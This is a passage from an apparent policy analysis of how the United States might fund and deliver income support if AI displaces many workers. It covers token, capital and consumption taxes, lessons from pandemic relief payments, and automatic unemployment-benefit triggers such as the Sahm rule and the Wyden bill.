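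Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no say in the paper. The sequence makes economic sense, but a consumption tax also falls on people living off their savings after losing a job. The tax would be hard to defend without a payment that returns at least as much as they pay in tax.

### Comparing the sources of money

The estimates below are rough, and most ignore how people and companies would respond. The corporate row assumes doubling the tax rate would double receipts. The consumption row uses official estimates from 2024, and the stakes row assumes a public fund pays out 4% of its value each year.

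| Source | Example | Yield per year | Per adult | Speed | Likely opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 20% on all income | $3.2 trillion | $12,000 | Months, through payrolls | Most people above the break-even point |
| Consumption tax | 5% on most spending | About $400 billion | $1,500 | A year or more to set up | Retailers, pensioners, anti-tax groups |
| Capital tax | Corporate rate of 42% instead of 21% | At most $404 billion | $1,500 | About a year | Investors and most large companies |
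| AI tax | 3% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue | $3.2 billion | $12 | At least a year | AI companies and their customers |
| Public stakes | $1 trillion of stock | $40 billion | $150 | Years | AI companies and their shareholders |
| Borrowing | No fixed limit | Any amount | Any amount | Days | Deficit opponents and, eventually, lenders |

Only broad-based taxes come close to funding a UBI. Capital taxes have the clearest connection to automation, and governments can raise them in ways other than increasing the corporate rate. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) examines options for taxing wealthy investors and large corporations. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, these options would tax gains as they build up or when heirs receive them, and limit the use of offshore tax havens.

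Narrower changes raise little. Senator Mark Warner would stop data-centre owners from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The Tax Foundation estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $11 per adult a year. The yield is small because owners would still deduct the cost later. Representative Andrea Salinas estimates that her proposed tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity would raise $1.76 billion a year.

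Other democracies face a different problem, because American companies own much of the AI they use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns its AI with one that pays licence fees abroad. In the simulations, the country that owns its AI can capture the gains through progressive income and wealth taxes. In the importing country, corporate, robot and token taxes miss most of the gains, so it needs to tax AI revenue earned within its borders or the licence fees sent abroad. If Britain or France funded an AI dividend this way, it might provoke a trade dispute with the United States as well as an argument at home.

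### The Casar token tax

The most detailed bill to tax AI directly is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It covers certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models, and excludes some research and non-profit uses. These companies would pay the higher of two amounts. The first is 2% of the market value of the tokens (small units of text or other data) that they process, and the second is 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with related companies.

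If V is the value of the tokens and R the revenue, the tax is

max(0.02 × V, 0.03 × R)

The token part therefore applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as might happen at a company that gives away much of its service or uses it internally. Both rates stay at their starting levels until U-4 passes 5%, then rise with it. U-4 is an unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, according to PRIA's legislation-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

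All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. It would give competitive grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training. The bill provides no cash to people without work, so it is closer to a small job guarantee than to a UBI.

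At the starting rate, the tax would raise about $3.2 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI. If each job cost $50,000 including benefits, that would pay for about 65,000 jobs, compared with 14 million more people out of work in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Other companies would pay too, and both revenue and rates could rise, but the gap is very large. One supporter quoted in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many workers. That is true, but it could also raise little if employers, rather than AI companies, keep most of the savings.

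Casar argues in The American Prospect that the tax is practical because AI companies already count usage to bill their largest customers. Wossnig reviews several objections to token taxes, including that companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could change the count without changing the service. Prices per token have also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token could soon be far too high. Casar's bill avoids much of these problems by taxing the tokens' value, with revenue as an alternative tax base.

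The tax would be harder to enforce on companies that download models and run them themselves. Such a company would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, which it could easily deny. A tax on American providers could also make foreign services more attractive. And a low rate on revenue can be a high rate on profit. In an example from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, a data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% revenue tax would take $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit.

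### Public stakes and borrowing

A public fund that owned part of the AI companies could benefit from their growth without needing a new tax rate each year. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would obtain the stock through a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would also tax shares that the companies issue later, including stock awards to employees. Without this rule, the companies could shrink the public's stake by issuing more shares. Some companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest before the tax applied.

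The difficulty is the size of the fund. If it pays out a share p of its value each year, a dividend of D dollars for each of 270 million adults requires a fund worth

270 million × D / p

At a 4% payout, paying $100 a month would require $8.1 trillion of stock, and paying $1,000 a month would require $81 trillion. While the companies are losing money, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow against them to make any payments. The government might still benefit from buying its stakes early, when the shares may be cheap relative to their future earnings.

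Borrowing is the fastest option and works best as a temporary measure. Paying 5 million people $2,000 a month for a year would cost $120 billion, which the government could borrow in an emergency. Borrowing for a full UBI would raise the 2030 deficit from $2.2 trillion to about $5.4 trillion, and the government would have to borrow again every year. In Wossnig's simulations, a state that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue ends up with debt that grows faster than its economy.

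### Whether a UBI would slow automation

Where the money comes from may also affect how many people lose their jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose it has seven firms, and one saves $2,800 a month by replacing a worker paid $4,000 with AI that costs $1,200. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through benefits or new work, and would have spent half of the $2,800 still missing on the industry's products. Sales across the industry fall by $1,400 a month, but the firm that automated loses only $200 of that, and its six rivals lose the rest.

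Each further task costs more to automate, so the firm stops when the cost of the next one reaches $2,600, which is the $2,800 it would save minus the $200 in sales it would lose. If all seven firms decided together, they would subtract all seven firms' losses and stop at $1,400. If the cost rises steadily, as the model assumes, firms deciding separately automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit. In general, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that maximises combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of firms and k is how steeply the cost rises.

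A UBI doesn't change how profitable it is to replace the worker, because it adds the same amount to the industry's sales whether or not a particular firm automates. A tax on profits doesn't change this either, because it reduces the saving and the loss in the same proportion. The model's solution is a tax of $1,200 on each automated job, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose. Casar's 3% tax would add $36 to the employer's $1,200 AI bill, while dismissing the worker would save about $306 in payroll tax. His tax would therefore offset only a small part of the tax advantage that he says it would help cancel out.

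Payments aimed at displaced workers do better in this model than a UBI. If unemployment benefits let workers recover 65% of their pay instead of 30%, the lost sales would halve to $700 and the firms would have less reason to regret automating. A negative income tax would have a similar effect.

The model covers one industry with identical firms and has no central bank to counteract falling demand. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not been large enough to make the effect easy to detect. The model is a good reason not to expect a UBI to prevent layoffs, but it is weaker evidence for a particular tax rate.

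### What to tax if machines do most of the work

For the longer run, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask which taxes would still reduce inequality if AI could do every essential task. They describe output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, H is human mental work and AI is software. Machines need instructions from either people or software, and neither machines nor instructions are much use without the other. Once software can replace people entirely, instructions become abundant because companies can copy software almost for free. Chips and robots remain scarce because someone has to build them, so their owners eventually receive nearly all of the economy's income.

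A token tax therefore falls on a shrinking share of income, however high its rate, while a capital tax falls on the growing share. If the government distributes the revenue from a capital tax at rate τ as equal payments, the variance of incomes is multiplied by (1 − τ)², so a 50% tax would halve the income gaps between people. The payments would have to rise with capital income, because a fixed payment of $12,000 would matter less and less in a fast-growing economy.

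Giving everyone shares in the capital would achieve much the same distribution, and the payments would rise automatically. But sales of the shares would have to be restricted, or ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues suspect shares would also be more politically durable, because owners who pay a capital tax have reasons to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

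These results describe where the economy would end up, without dates or dollar amounts. Before then, the income of AI companies could rise sharply, and a token tax might reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital. That makes a token tax reasonable as a temporary measure. But if a government sets the tax high enough to discourage layoffs, it will collect less money, so a permanent guarantee should not depend on this tax.

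### Competition from Social Security

An income guarantee would also have to compete with Social Security for any new tax revenue. Official projections show Social Security's pension trust fund running out in about 2032, after which incoming revenue would cover only about three-quarters of promised benefits. Job loss would bring that date closer, because payroll taxes fund most of the programme. If 14 million people who each earned $48,000 a year stopped working, Social Security would lose about $83 billion in annual revenue.

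Congress is very unlikely to let pensions fall by a quarter, because older Americans vote so reliably. The deadline for preventing that cut could help an income guarantee if legislators used it to pass a broad tax on capital that paid for both pensions and the guarantee. But if they rescue pensions first, they may use up the taxes on wealth and profits that voters find easiest to accept.

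## Getting payments to everyone

In April 2020 the US government sent almost 80 million relief payments within three weeks of the law that authorised them. Two and a half years later, 9 to 10 million eligible people might still not have received theirs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Millions of People May Still Be Eligible For COVID-19 Stimulus Payments* (2022). The United States can pay most adults quickly, but many of the people it misses have little or no income and would need an income guarantee most.

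### What a government needs in order to pay every adult

To pay every adult, a government needs a list of people, a way for them to prove who they are, and a current bank account or address for each. It also needs a way to correct mistakes and enough staff to do so. American agencies have most of this, but no single agency has all of it.

| Need | Who has it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| List of people | Social Security Administration, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | People who don't file tax returns; unrecorded deaths and moves abroad |
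| Proof of identity | States (driving licences), State Department (passports) | Adults with no current photo ID |
| Account or address | IRS, Social Security, Department of Veterans Affairs | People without a bank account, people who have moved |
| Corrections | IRS phone lines, Social Security's local offices | People who can't get through or can't travel |
| Sending the money | Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service | Depends on the other agencies' records |

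Social Security's file covers everyone who has ever received a number, including people who have since died or left the country. Robles (2026) reported in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* that the agency recently corrected millions of these records. The IRS has more information about where people live and bank, because most adults file a return every year, and employers and banks send it reports on many people who don't.

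Some unemployed graduates face a different problem. The law excluded adults whom someone else could claim as a dependent from the first two rounds of relief payments. This ruled out many students and some recent graduates supported by their parents, even though the government knew who they were.

### The direct payments of 2020 and 2021

The dates and totals below come from GAO's *Stimulus Checks*.

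| Round | Maximum per adult | Days from law to first payments | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2020 | $1,200 | 14 | 168.2 million | $280 billion |
| Second, 2020–21 | $600 | 2 | 152.4 million | $147.9 billion |
| Third, 2021 | $1,400 | 6 | 175.8 million | $409.6 billion |

In 2008 the IRS took about ten weeks to start sending a similar payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)*. It got faster again between the first and second rounds of pandemic payments. Murphy (2021) found in *Economic Impact Payments* that only 45% of first-round payments went out in the first wave, and that reaching 90% took almost four months. In the second round, 77% went out in the first wave, and reaching 90% took less than three weeks. The IRS could reuse the list of people and accounts it had compiled in the spring, which is a good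 reason to get a payment system working before an emergency.

People without a bank account on file waited longest. According to a congressional memo from April 2020, the IRS would issue only about 5 million paper cheques a week, and some people might not get theirs until mid-August (PBS, *Some in U.S. may not get stimulus checks until August*). The government beat that forecast and had sent 35 million cheques by the end of May. It also sent prepaid debit cards, but many people mistook them for junk mail and threw them away (Accounting Today, *IRS sent over $800M in potentially improper recovery rebate payments*).

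Among the recipients whose source of information GAO could trace, the government had identified about 134 million from tax returns by the end of September 2020. It had identified another 21 million, who did not file returns, from Social Security, veterans' and railway pension records. People in neither group had to register on an IRS website, and about 5.5 million did. In April, the Treasury had estimated that 14 million people were in neither group, according to WISH-TV's *GAO*. In September, the IRS wrote to almost 9 million people who might be missing a payment.

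The delay fell heavily on the poor. The Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time* describes a mid-to-late May survey in which four in ten working-age adults in poverty said they had received nothing. More than half of the people in poverty who had not been paid had no bank account.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later identified about 10 million people who were potentially eligible for the first two rounds but had received nothing by late May 2021. TIGTA's *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022) records that the IRS refused to take further steps to reach them. They could still claim the money by filing a return, but most had no other reason to file one.

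The payments were mostly accurate. GAO put improper payments in the first round at about 2%. TIGTA (2025) found that the IRS calculated the right amount for 99.48% of recipients in the third round. But the IRS also sent $1.9 billion to potentially ineligible people and failed to send $1.6 billion to 644,705 potentially eligible people.

### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

Unemployment insurance did much worse. Each state runs its own system, and several still used software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. New claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. Websites crashed, and New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew COBOL.

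The age of these systems also determined how much people received. Members of Congress had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full, but Labor Department officials warned that many states would need months to reprogramme their computers to calculate individual amounts. Congress instead added $600 a week to everyone's benefit, roughly the gap between the average benefit and the average wage.

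The flat sum gave most people either more or less than they had lost in wages. In a state that paid half of the former wage, up to $450 a week, a shop worker who had earned $500 a week would receive $250 plus the $600 supplement, or 170% of the old wage. An accountant who had earned $1,500 would receive $450 plus $600, or 70%. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. Opponents made this their main argument against renewing the supplement.

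Congress also created a temporary benefit for self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. States took more than five weeks on average to start paying it, according to the Labor Department's inspector general, and many claimants waited for months. States had no wage records for these workers, so for most of 2020 applicants could report their own earnings without documentation. Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits in several states at once.

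GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud during the pandemic cost $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits. States had recovered only $1.2 billion of that by May 2023. They also recovered $5.6 billion in other overpayments, which include honest mistakes. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department thinks GAO's method probably overstates the fraud but does not dispute that it was rampant early in the pandemic.

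Even if the true figure were half of GAO's, the fraud rate would be well above the improper payment rate for the relief cheques. The IRS mostly sent money to people it already had records of, whereas the states invited applications from people they knew nothing about. A government that has a good list of recipients before a crisis can therefore pay faster and lose less to fraud.

### Registers and digital payments abroad

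Denmark already has a list of residents and a bank account on file for almost every adult, so a government that wanted to pay a basic income would mostly have to decide the amount. Residents get a personal number at birth or arrival, and the law requires adults to name one bank account, the NemKonto ("easy account"), for all payments from public bodies. Parliament passed the law in 2003, and the system opened in November 2005.

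A register is much less useful if it isn't linked to bank accounts. Japan also keeps a register of its residents, and in April 2020 it approved 100,000 yen (about $930) for each of them. But officials didn't have people's bank details, so households had to send in forms, and local staff checked online applications against the register by hand. Some large cities were still processing the forms well into the summer.

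India had the opposite problem. It had opened hundreds of millions of basic bank accounts since 2014, and in April 2020 it began paying 500 rupees a month into the accounts of about 200 million women. The money went out within days, but researchers at Yale estimated that more than half of poor women might miss it because they lacked the right kind of account.

Togo had neither a population register nor tax records for most of its workers. But its government had a new voter roll, drawn up for the February 2020 presidential election, which covered most adults and listed their occupation and home district. In April the government launched a programme called Novissi for informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Applicants dialled a short code, which worked on basic mobile phones without internet access, and typed in their voter card number. Software checked their occupation and district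 against the roll. If they qualified, the money arrived in a mobile payment account, often within minutes. Women received about $21 a month and men a little less. The programme paid more than half a million people in its first months.

The government wanted to extend the programme to rural areas, but the voter roll did not show who was poorest. It worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers to choose the 100 poorest districts from satellite images. They then compared survey answers with phone use to find patterns that indicated poverty, and used those patterns to estimate how poor each person was. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed 4–21% fewer of the poor than the geographic alternatives the government had considered. But it would have missed 9–35% more than a full register of households' circumstances, which Togo didn't have. People with no phone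 or no voter card could not apply.

The United States has far better records than Togo did, but they sit in separate federal and state offices, and privacy law limits those offices' power to share them. Togo's advantage was that one agency could match a recent list to a payment method almost everyone could use.

### What American agencies could manage in late 2026

The IRS would probably have to deliver any large cash payment, and it has lost many of its staff. According to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), 31,273 employees left or agreed to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. After new hiring, the workforce had shrunk by 28%, from about 104,000 to 75,000. The technology department lost 42% of its employees to departures and reassignments. The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS'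 to get more out of agency's workforce*.

The cuts did less damage to the 2026 tax season than many people had feared. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), an independent office within the IRS, reports that the agency processed 139 million returns and sent 98% of refunds by direct deposit. Automated systems handled most of this work. Heckman's *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (2026) reports that TIGTA considers the IRS's headcount "consistent with historical staffing", though the agency lost many experienced people.

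People who needed help from IRS staff had a harder time. Staff answered 21% of 48 million calls, although automated messages dealt with some of the rest. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for a resolution. The government is also phasing out paper cheques, and the IRS sent about 4 million notices to people whose returns had missing or incorrect bank details. The notices told them to use an online account that most taxpayers do not have, and many refunds were delayed by six weeks or more. Cheques reached about 35 million people in the spring of 2020, so a new round of payments could now serve some of the poorest recipients less well than that one did.

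Social Security had 49,683 employees in February 2026, the fewest since 1967, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). It pays about three times as many people as it did in 1967, though computers now do far more of the work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that more than 3,000 of the employees it lost had helped visitors and callers.

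In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration replies that its phone service improved in the 2025 financial year and that its inspector general agrees. But it achieved this partly by moving staff from other work, and its processing centres had a backlog of six million cases in March 2026, according to the Alliance for Retired Americans' *New Report Confirms Steep Decline in Social Security Administration Staffing Levels* (2026). Pensioners would be easy to pay because regular payments go out automatically, but with this backlog the agency would struggle to enrol millions of new people or check their identity.

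State unemployment offices may be no better prepared for a surge in claims than they were in 2020. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reports that Congress gave states money in 2021 to modernise their systems but took back hundreds of millions of dollars of it in the 2023 debt ceiling deal. GAO put the unemployment insurance system on its list of high-risk programmes, and in 2023 the Labor Department had still not fully carried out 16 of GAO's 26 recommendations.

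The 2025 tax and spending law created "Trump Accounts," which parents can open for a child under 18. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. The money goes into stock market funds, and nobody can normally withdraw it until the year the child turns 18, so the accounts are a poor way to help adults pay rent. Because parents have to enroll, the accounts are also likely to miss some of the same families that the relief payments missed. The design would better suit an AI dividend paid in shares, since a similar account for adults could hold the stock and pay out its earnings, but Congress would have to change the law first.

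### Speed, cost and accuracy

A universal payment is the quickest because officials need to know only that a person is an adult who lives in the country. But it costs about twenty times as much as paying the same amount per person only to the additional people who would be out of work in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

Limiting payments by income saves money but relies on information that is often out of date. The first relief payment fell by 5 cents for each dollar of income above $75,000, so a single adult with an income Y above that level received

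1,200 − 0.05 × (Y − 75,000)

until the payment reached zero at $99,000. The IRS used income from 2018 or 2019. A programmer who had earned $96,000 in 2019 and lost the job in March 2020 therefore received only $150 that spring. The other $1,050 came after the programmer filed a 2020 tax return, nearly a year after the layoff. A negative income tax would have the same problem if it relied on annual returns. Monthly reports from employers would fix much of it, but wouldn't cover the self-employed.

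Congress could instead pay everyone at once and recover the money from people with high incomes through the next year's taxes. In 2020, it chose to let people keep the payment even if their income turned out to be too high. Recovering the money would cut the final cost, but the government would still have to borrow the full amount at first, and some people would face a tax bill they had not planned for.

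Identity checks involve a similar choice. Weak checks let criminals claim unemployment benefits in other people's names. Strict checks stopped more than 14 million tax returns for review in 2026. More than a million people waited longer than the normal processing time for their refunds, with an average wait of about five and a half weeks. A sensible compromise for an income guarantee is to make the first monthly payment after a quick automated check and require full proof of identity before the second or third. A false claim would then cost $1,000 or $2,000, and honest applicants with missing documents would have some money while they looked for them.

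### What to build before it is needed

The times below are rough estimates, based on precedents where they exist. The law in step 1 has to come first, but the next four steps can overlap and could be finished about two years later. At the pace of Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly 7 million more Americans would lose their work in those two years. The IRS could already pay most of them if they had filed a recent return.

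1. **Legal authority: six weeks to eleven months**, going by recent large laws. Congress would have to let the tax, Social Security and state benefit agencies combine their records for this purpose, and let the Treasury pay people who haven't filed a return.
2. **A list of all adults: about a year.** The IRS could start with the wage and income reports it already receives, which the Economic Security Project proposed using to pay non-filers automatically in *Benefits Access and Equity* (2021). State records of food aid and Medicaid would add many people with no reported income.
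3. **A payment account for every adult: about two years**, as in Denmark. The Treasury would need to offer a free account or card to people without a bank, and keep paper cheques for those who can use neither.
4. **Identity checks in person: about a year.** Post offices are the obvious place, since they handed out the forms for Social Security numbers in 1936 and already accept passport applications.
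5. **Staff to correct mistakes: one to two years** to hire and train, and longer if experienced employees keep leaving. Phone lines alone would not be enough, because the people hardest to reach often need help in person.
6. **New state unemployment systems: three to five years or more.** Each state would need software that can change benefit amounts quickly, pay a percentage of past wages and compare claims with those in other states.
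7. **A small payment to everyone: once a year from the second or third year.** Even $20 per adult, at a cost of about $5.4 billion, would reveal closed accounts, old addresses and missing people while the consequences were still minor.

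## Laws that start payments automatically when jobs disappear

An automatic trigger is a rule in an existing law that starts or raises payments when a statistic crosses a set level. Legislators settle the amounts while few people are out of work, and the payments begin without another vote once jobs disappear. Even with a payment system that reached every adult, Congress could otherwise still have to pass a law before sending any money.

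Lawyers call this contingency legislation. In 1813 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld trade restrictions that depended on whether the president found that Britain or France had stopped interfering with American shipping. Canada has used the technique for unemployment insurance for decades. It divides the country into 62 regions and uses the latest unemployment rate in each to determine how many hours of past work a claimant needs (420 to 700). The rate also helps determine how long benefits last (14 to 45 weeks). When unemployment rises enough in a region, benefits there become easier to get and last longer without a new vote in Parliament.

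### The trigger already in American law

The United States has had its own trigger since 1970. The Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high, or up to 20 weeks in some of them. The standard test uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming it. That rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

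Few unemployed people claim benefits, so the insured unemployment rate is usually far below the ordinary unemployment rate. In 2009, when unemployment was on its way to 10%, the national insured rate peaked at about 5%. Nearly 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to official figures in Fortune (2026). New claims held steady over the year to February 2026 while unemployment rose from 4.2% to 4.4%. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes the same gap between claims and unemployment and cites researchers who attribute it to differences between state rules.

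States can add a second test based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but most have not adopted it permanently, partly because they pay half the cost of the extra weeks. Both tests also compare unemployment with earlier years, which is a serious flaw if job loss is permanent. If a state's unemployment jumps to 10% and stays there, the state eventually stops qualifying because its rate is no longer rising. Congress had to relax the comparison in 2010 to keep benefits going.

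Because the trigger is so weak, Congress has repeatedly "scrambled" to create emergency programmes in recessions, as the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, puts it in *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. Those programmes expire unless Congress renews them. In the summer of 2010, with unemployment above 9%, it let emergency benefits lapse for about seven weeks.

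### The Sahm rule

A better trigger would respond to the first signs of trouble. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed sending people money automatically when unemployment rises quickly, whatever its level. If ūₜ is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, her indicator is

Sₜ = ūₜ − min(ūₜ₋₁, …, ūₜ₋₁₂)

The indicator is the current three-month average of the unemployment rate minus the lowest three-month average of the previous year. A value of 0.5 percentage points or more has marked the early months of every US recession since 1970. Averaging over three months keeps a single unusual month from triggering the indicator.

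Sahm's proposed payments would total 0.7% of GDP, or about $830 per adult today. The payments and the formula that triggers them were designed for recessions, in which most people eventually go back to work. If the unemployment rate climbs steadily, the formula's indicator settles at roughly the annual increase, so a rise slower than half a percentage point a year, or about 860,000 people, never triggers the payments.

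### The Wyden bill

On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden released a draft bill called the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, the most developed American proposal for automatic support. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. The bill would permanently raise standards for unemployment insurance, provide extra weeks of benefits during downturns, and offer new help to workers displaced by AI.

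The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would be at least

min(M, 0.75 × Q / 13)

where Q is what the worker earned in their best recent quarter and M is the state's maximum, which could be no lower than two-thirds of the average weekly wage there. A worker on $4,000 a month would receive $692 a week. In a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week and the lowest permitted maximum, someone on $8,000 a month would receive $800, or 43% of their pay. Benefits now replace less than 40% of wages on average, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. States would have to count recent earnings and stop rejecting people only because they want part-time work. They would have until January 2028 to comply.

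The trigger comes from an earlier version of the plan, which Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) explains. Thirteen extra weeks of benefits would start when the three-month average of state or national unemployment reached 5.5%, or when the national average rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year, which is essentially the Sahm rule. The extra weeks would increase to 26 at 6.5% unemployment, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%, and the federal government would pay for all of them.

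Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits under the new bill could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) calls this double the current 26 weeks. In the 2025 version of the bill, however, the 52 weeks were added to the regular 26, for a total of 78.

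The table applies the 2025 steps to Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which unemployment rises by about 2 percentage points a year from 4.0%. It assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another.

| National three-month average | Extra weeks | Months after the rise begins | Additional unemployed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points above its low | 13 | 4 | 1.1 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 16 | 4.6 million |
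| 7.5% | 39 | 22 | 6.3 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 28 | 8.0 million |

A worker laid off at the very beginning would have 26 weeks of regular benefits, and the first extension, of 13 weeks, would become available about two months before those ran out. That worker would use up all 39 weeks after nine months, but the second extension would not start until month sixteen. Lowering the second threshold to 5.5% would close most of that gap.

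The bill would create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance. In the 2025 version, this was $250 a week for 26 weeks, or about $1,080 a month, and it covered the self-employed and people looking for their first job, including the graduates whom firms have stopped hiring. The allowance would be available even when national unemployment was low, and high unemployment would extend it.

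The new part of the bill is called Transition Wages. Blake reports that people displaced by technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, and cites a Roll Call article that gives a total of up to two years. The figures agree if workers can combine 26 regular weeks, 52 extended weeks and 26 retraining weeks, or 104 in all. A pilot programme would help with tuition fees. Wyden released a separate draft that would tax data-centre operators to fund help for workers.

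Senator Ron Wyden has tried for years to pass a law that starts payments automatically when jobs disappear, but no version has been enacted. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) published a first draft a year into the pandemic. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) announced a second version, and its sponsors warned that without permanent reform the country was "just as unprepared for a major crisis" as before. The third, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), had seven sponsors, none of them Republican.

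Blake wrote before the midterms that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled committee. Wyden is now in line to chair that committee, which removes one obstacle. He will still have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump would still have to accept it. Republicans have supported narrower changes. The Senate Finance Committee (2024) announced a bill on fraud and access to benefits that Wyden wrote with Mike Crapo, and five other Republicans co-sponsored it. The Trump administration, however, is moving toward stricter requirements for claimants. In November, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed that every claimant complete at least five job-search activities a week.

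Extra weeks of federal benefits could probably pass through reconciliation, but some requirements for state programmes might break the Byrd rule. If Democrats have to choose, the trigger and the jobseeker's allowance would do more to help people who suddenly lose their jobs than the rest of the bill.

### How many jobs would have to disappear

Whether unemployment reaches 8.5% depends on what people do after losing a job. Let U be the number of unemployed people, L the labour force, J the number of jobs lost, and s the share of those who lost jobs and keep looking. The rate reaches 8.5% when

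(U + sJ) / (L − (1 − s)J) = 0.085

In November 2026, U was 6.9 million. At a rate of 4.0%, L is 6.9 / 0.04 = 172.5 million. If everyone keeps looking, s = 1 and the labour force stays the same size, so

6.9 + J = 0.085 × 172.5 = 14.66

and J is about 7.8 million. If half of them stop looking, s = 0.5 and

6.9 + 0.5J = 0.085 × (172.5 − 0.5J)

0.5425J = 7.76

which gives about 14.3 million. Almost twice as many people would have to lose their jobs before the longest benefits began. If three-quarters stopped looking, it would take 24.7 million.

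Unemployment benefits would keep some people counted as unemployed, because claimants have to look for work. But people may stop looking when their benefits run out or when they conclude that nobody is hiring in their occupation. The unemployment rate would then fall as their situation got worse, and the extra weeks of benefits could end for everyone else.

### Job loss that unemployment figures do not show

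Some of the harm AI may do would not raise unemployment, even if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work. An accountant whose pay falls from $8,000 a month to $4,000 is still employed. Millions of people could take pay cuts like this while unemployment stayed at 4.0%.

A stall in hiring young people would be almost as hard to detect. About 2 million Americans earn a bachelor's degree each year. If a quarter of one year's graduates found no work and kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to trigger the Sahm rule. Most would take some job or return to university, so the actual rise would be smaller. The unemployment rate also hides differences between groups. Demos' *Congress Can't Fix Affordability While Overlooking the Long-Term Unemployed* (2026) reports that Black workers account for a disproportionate share of long job searches.

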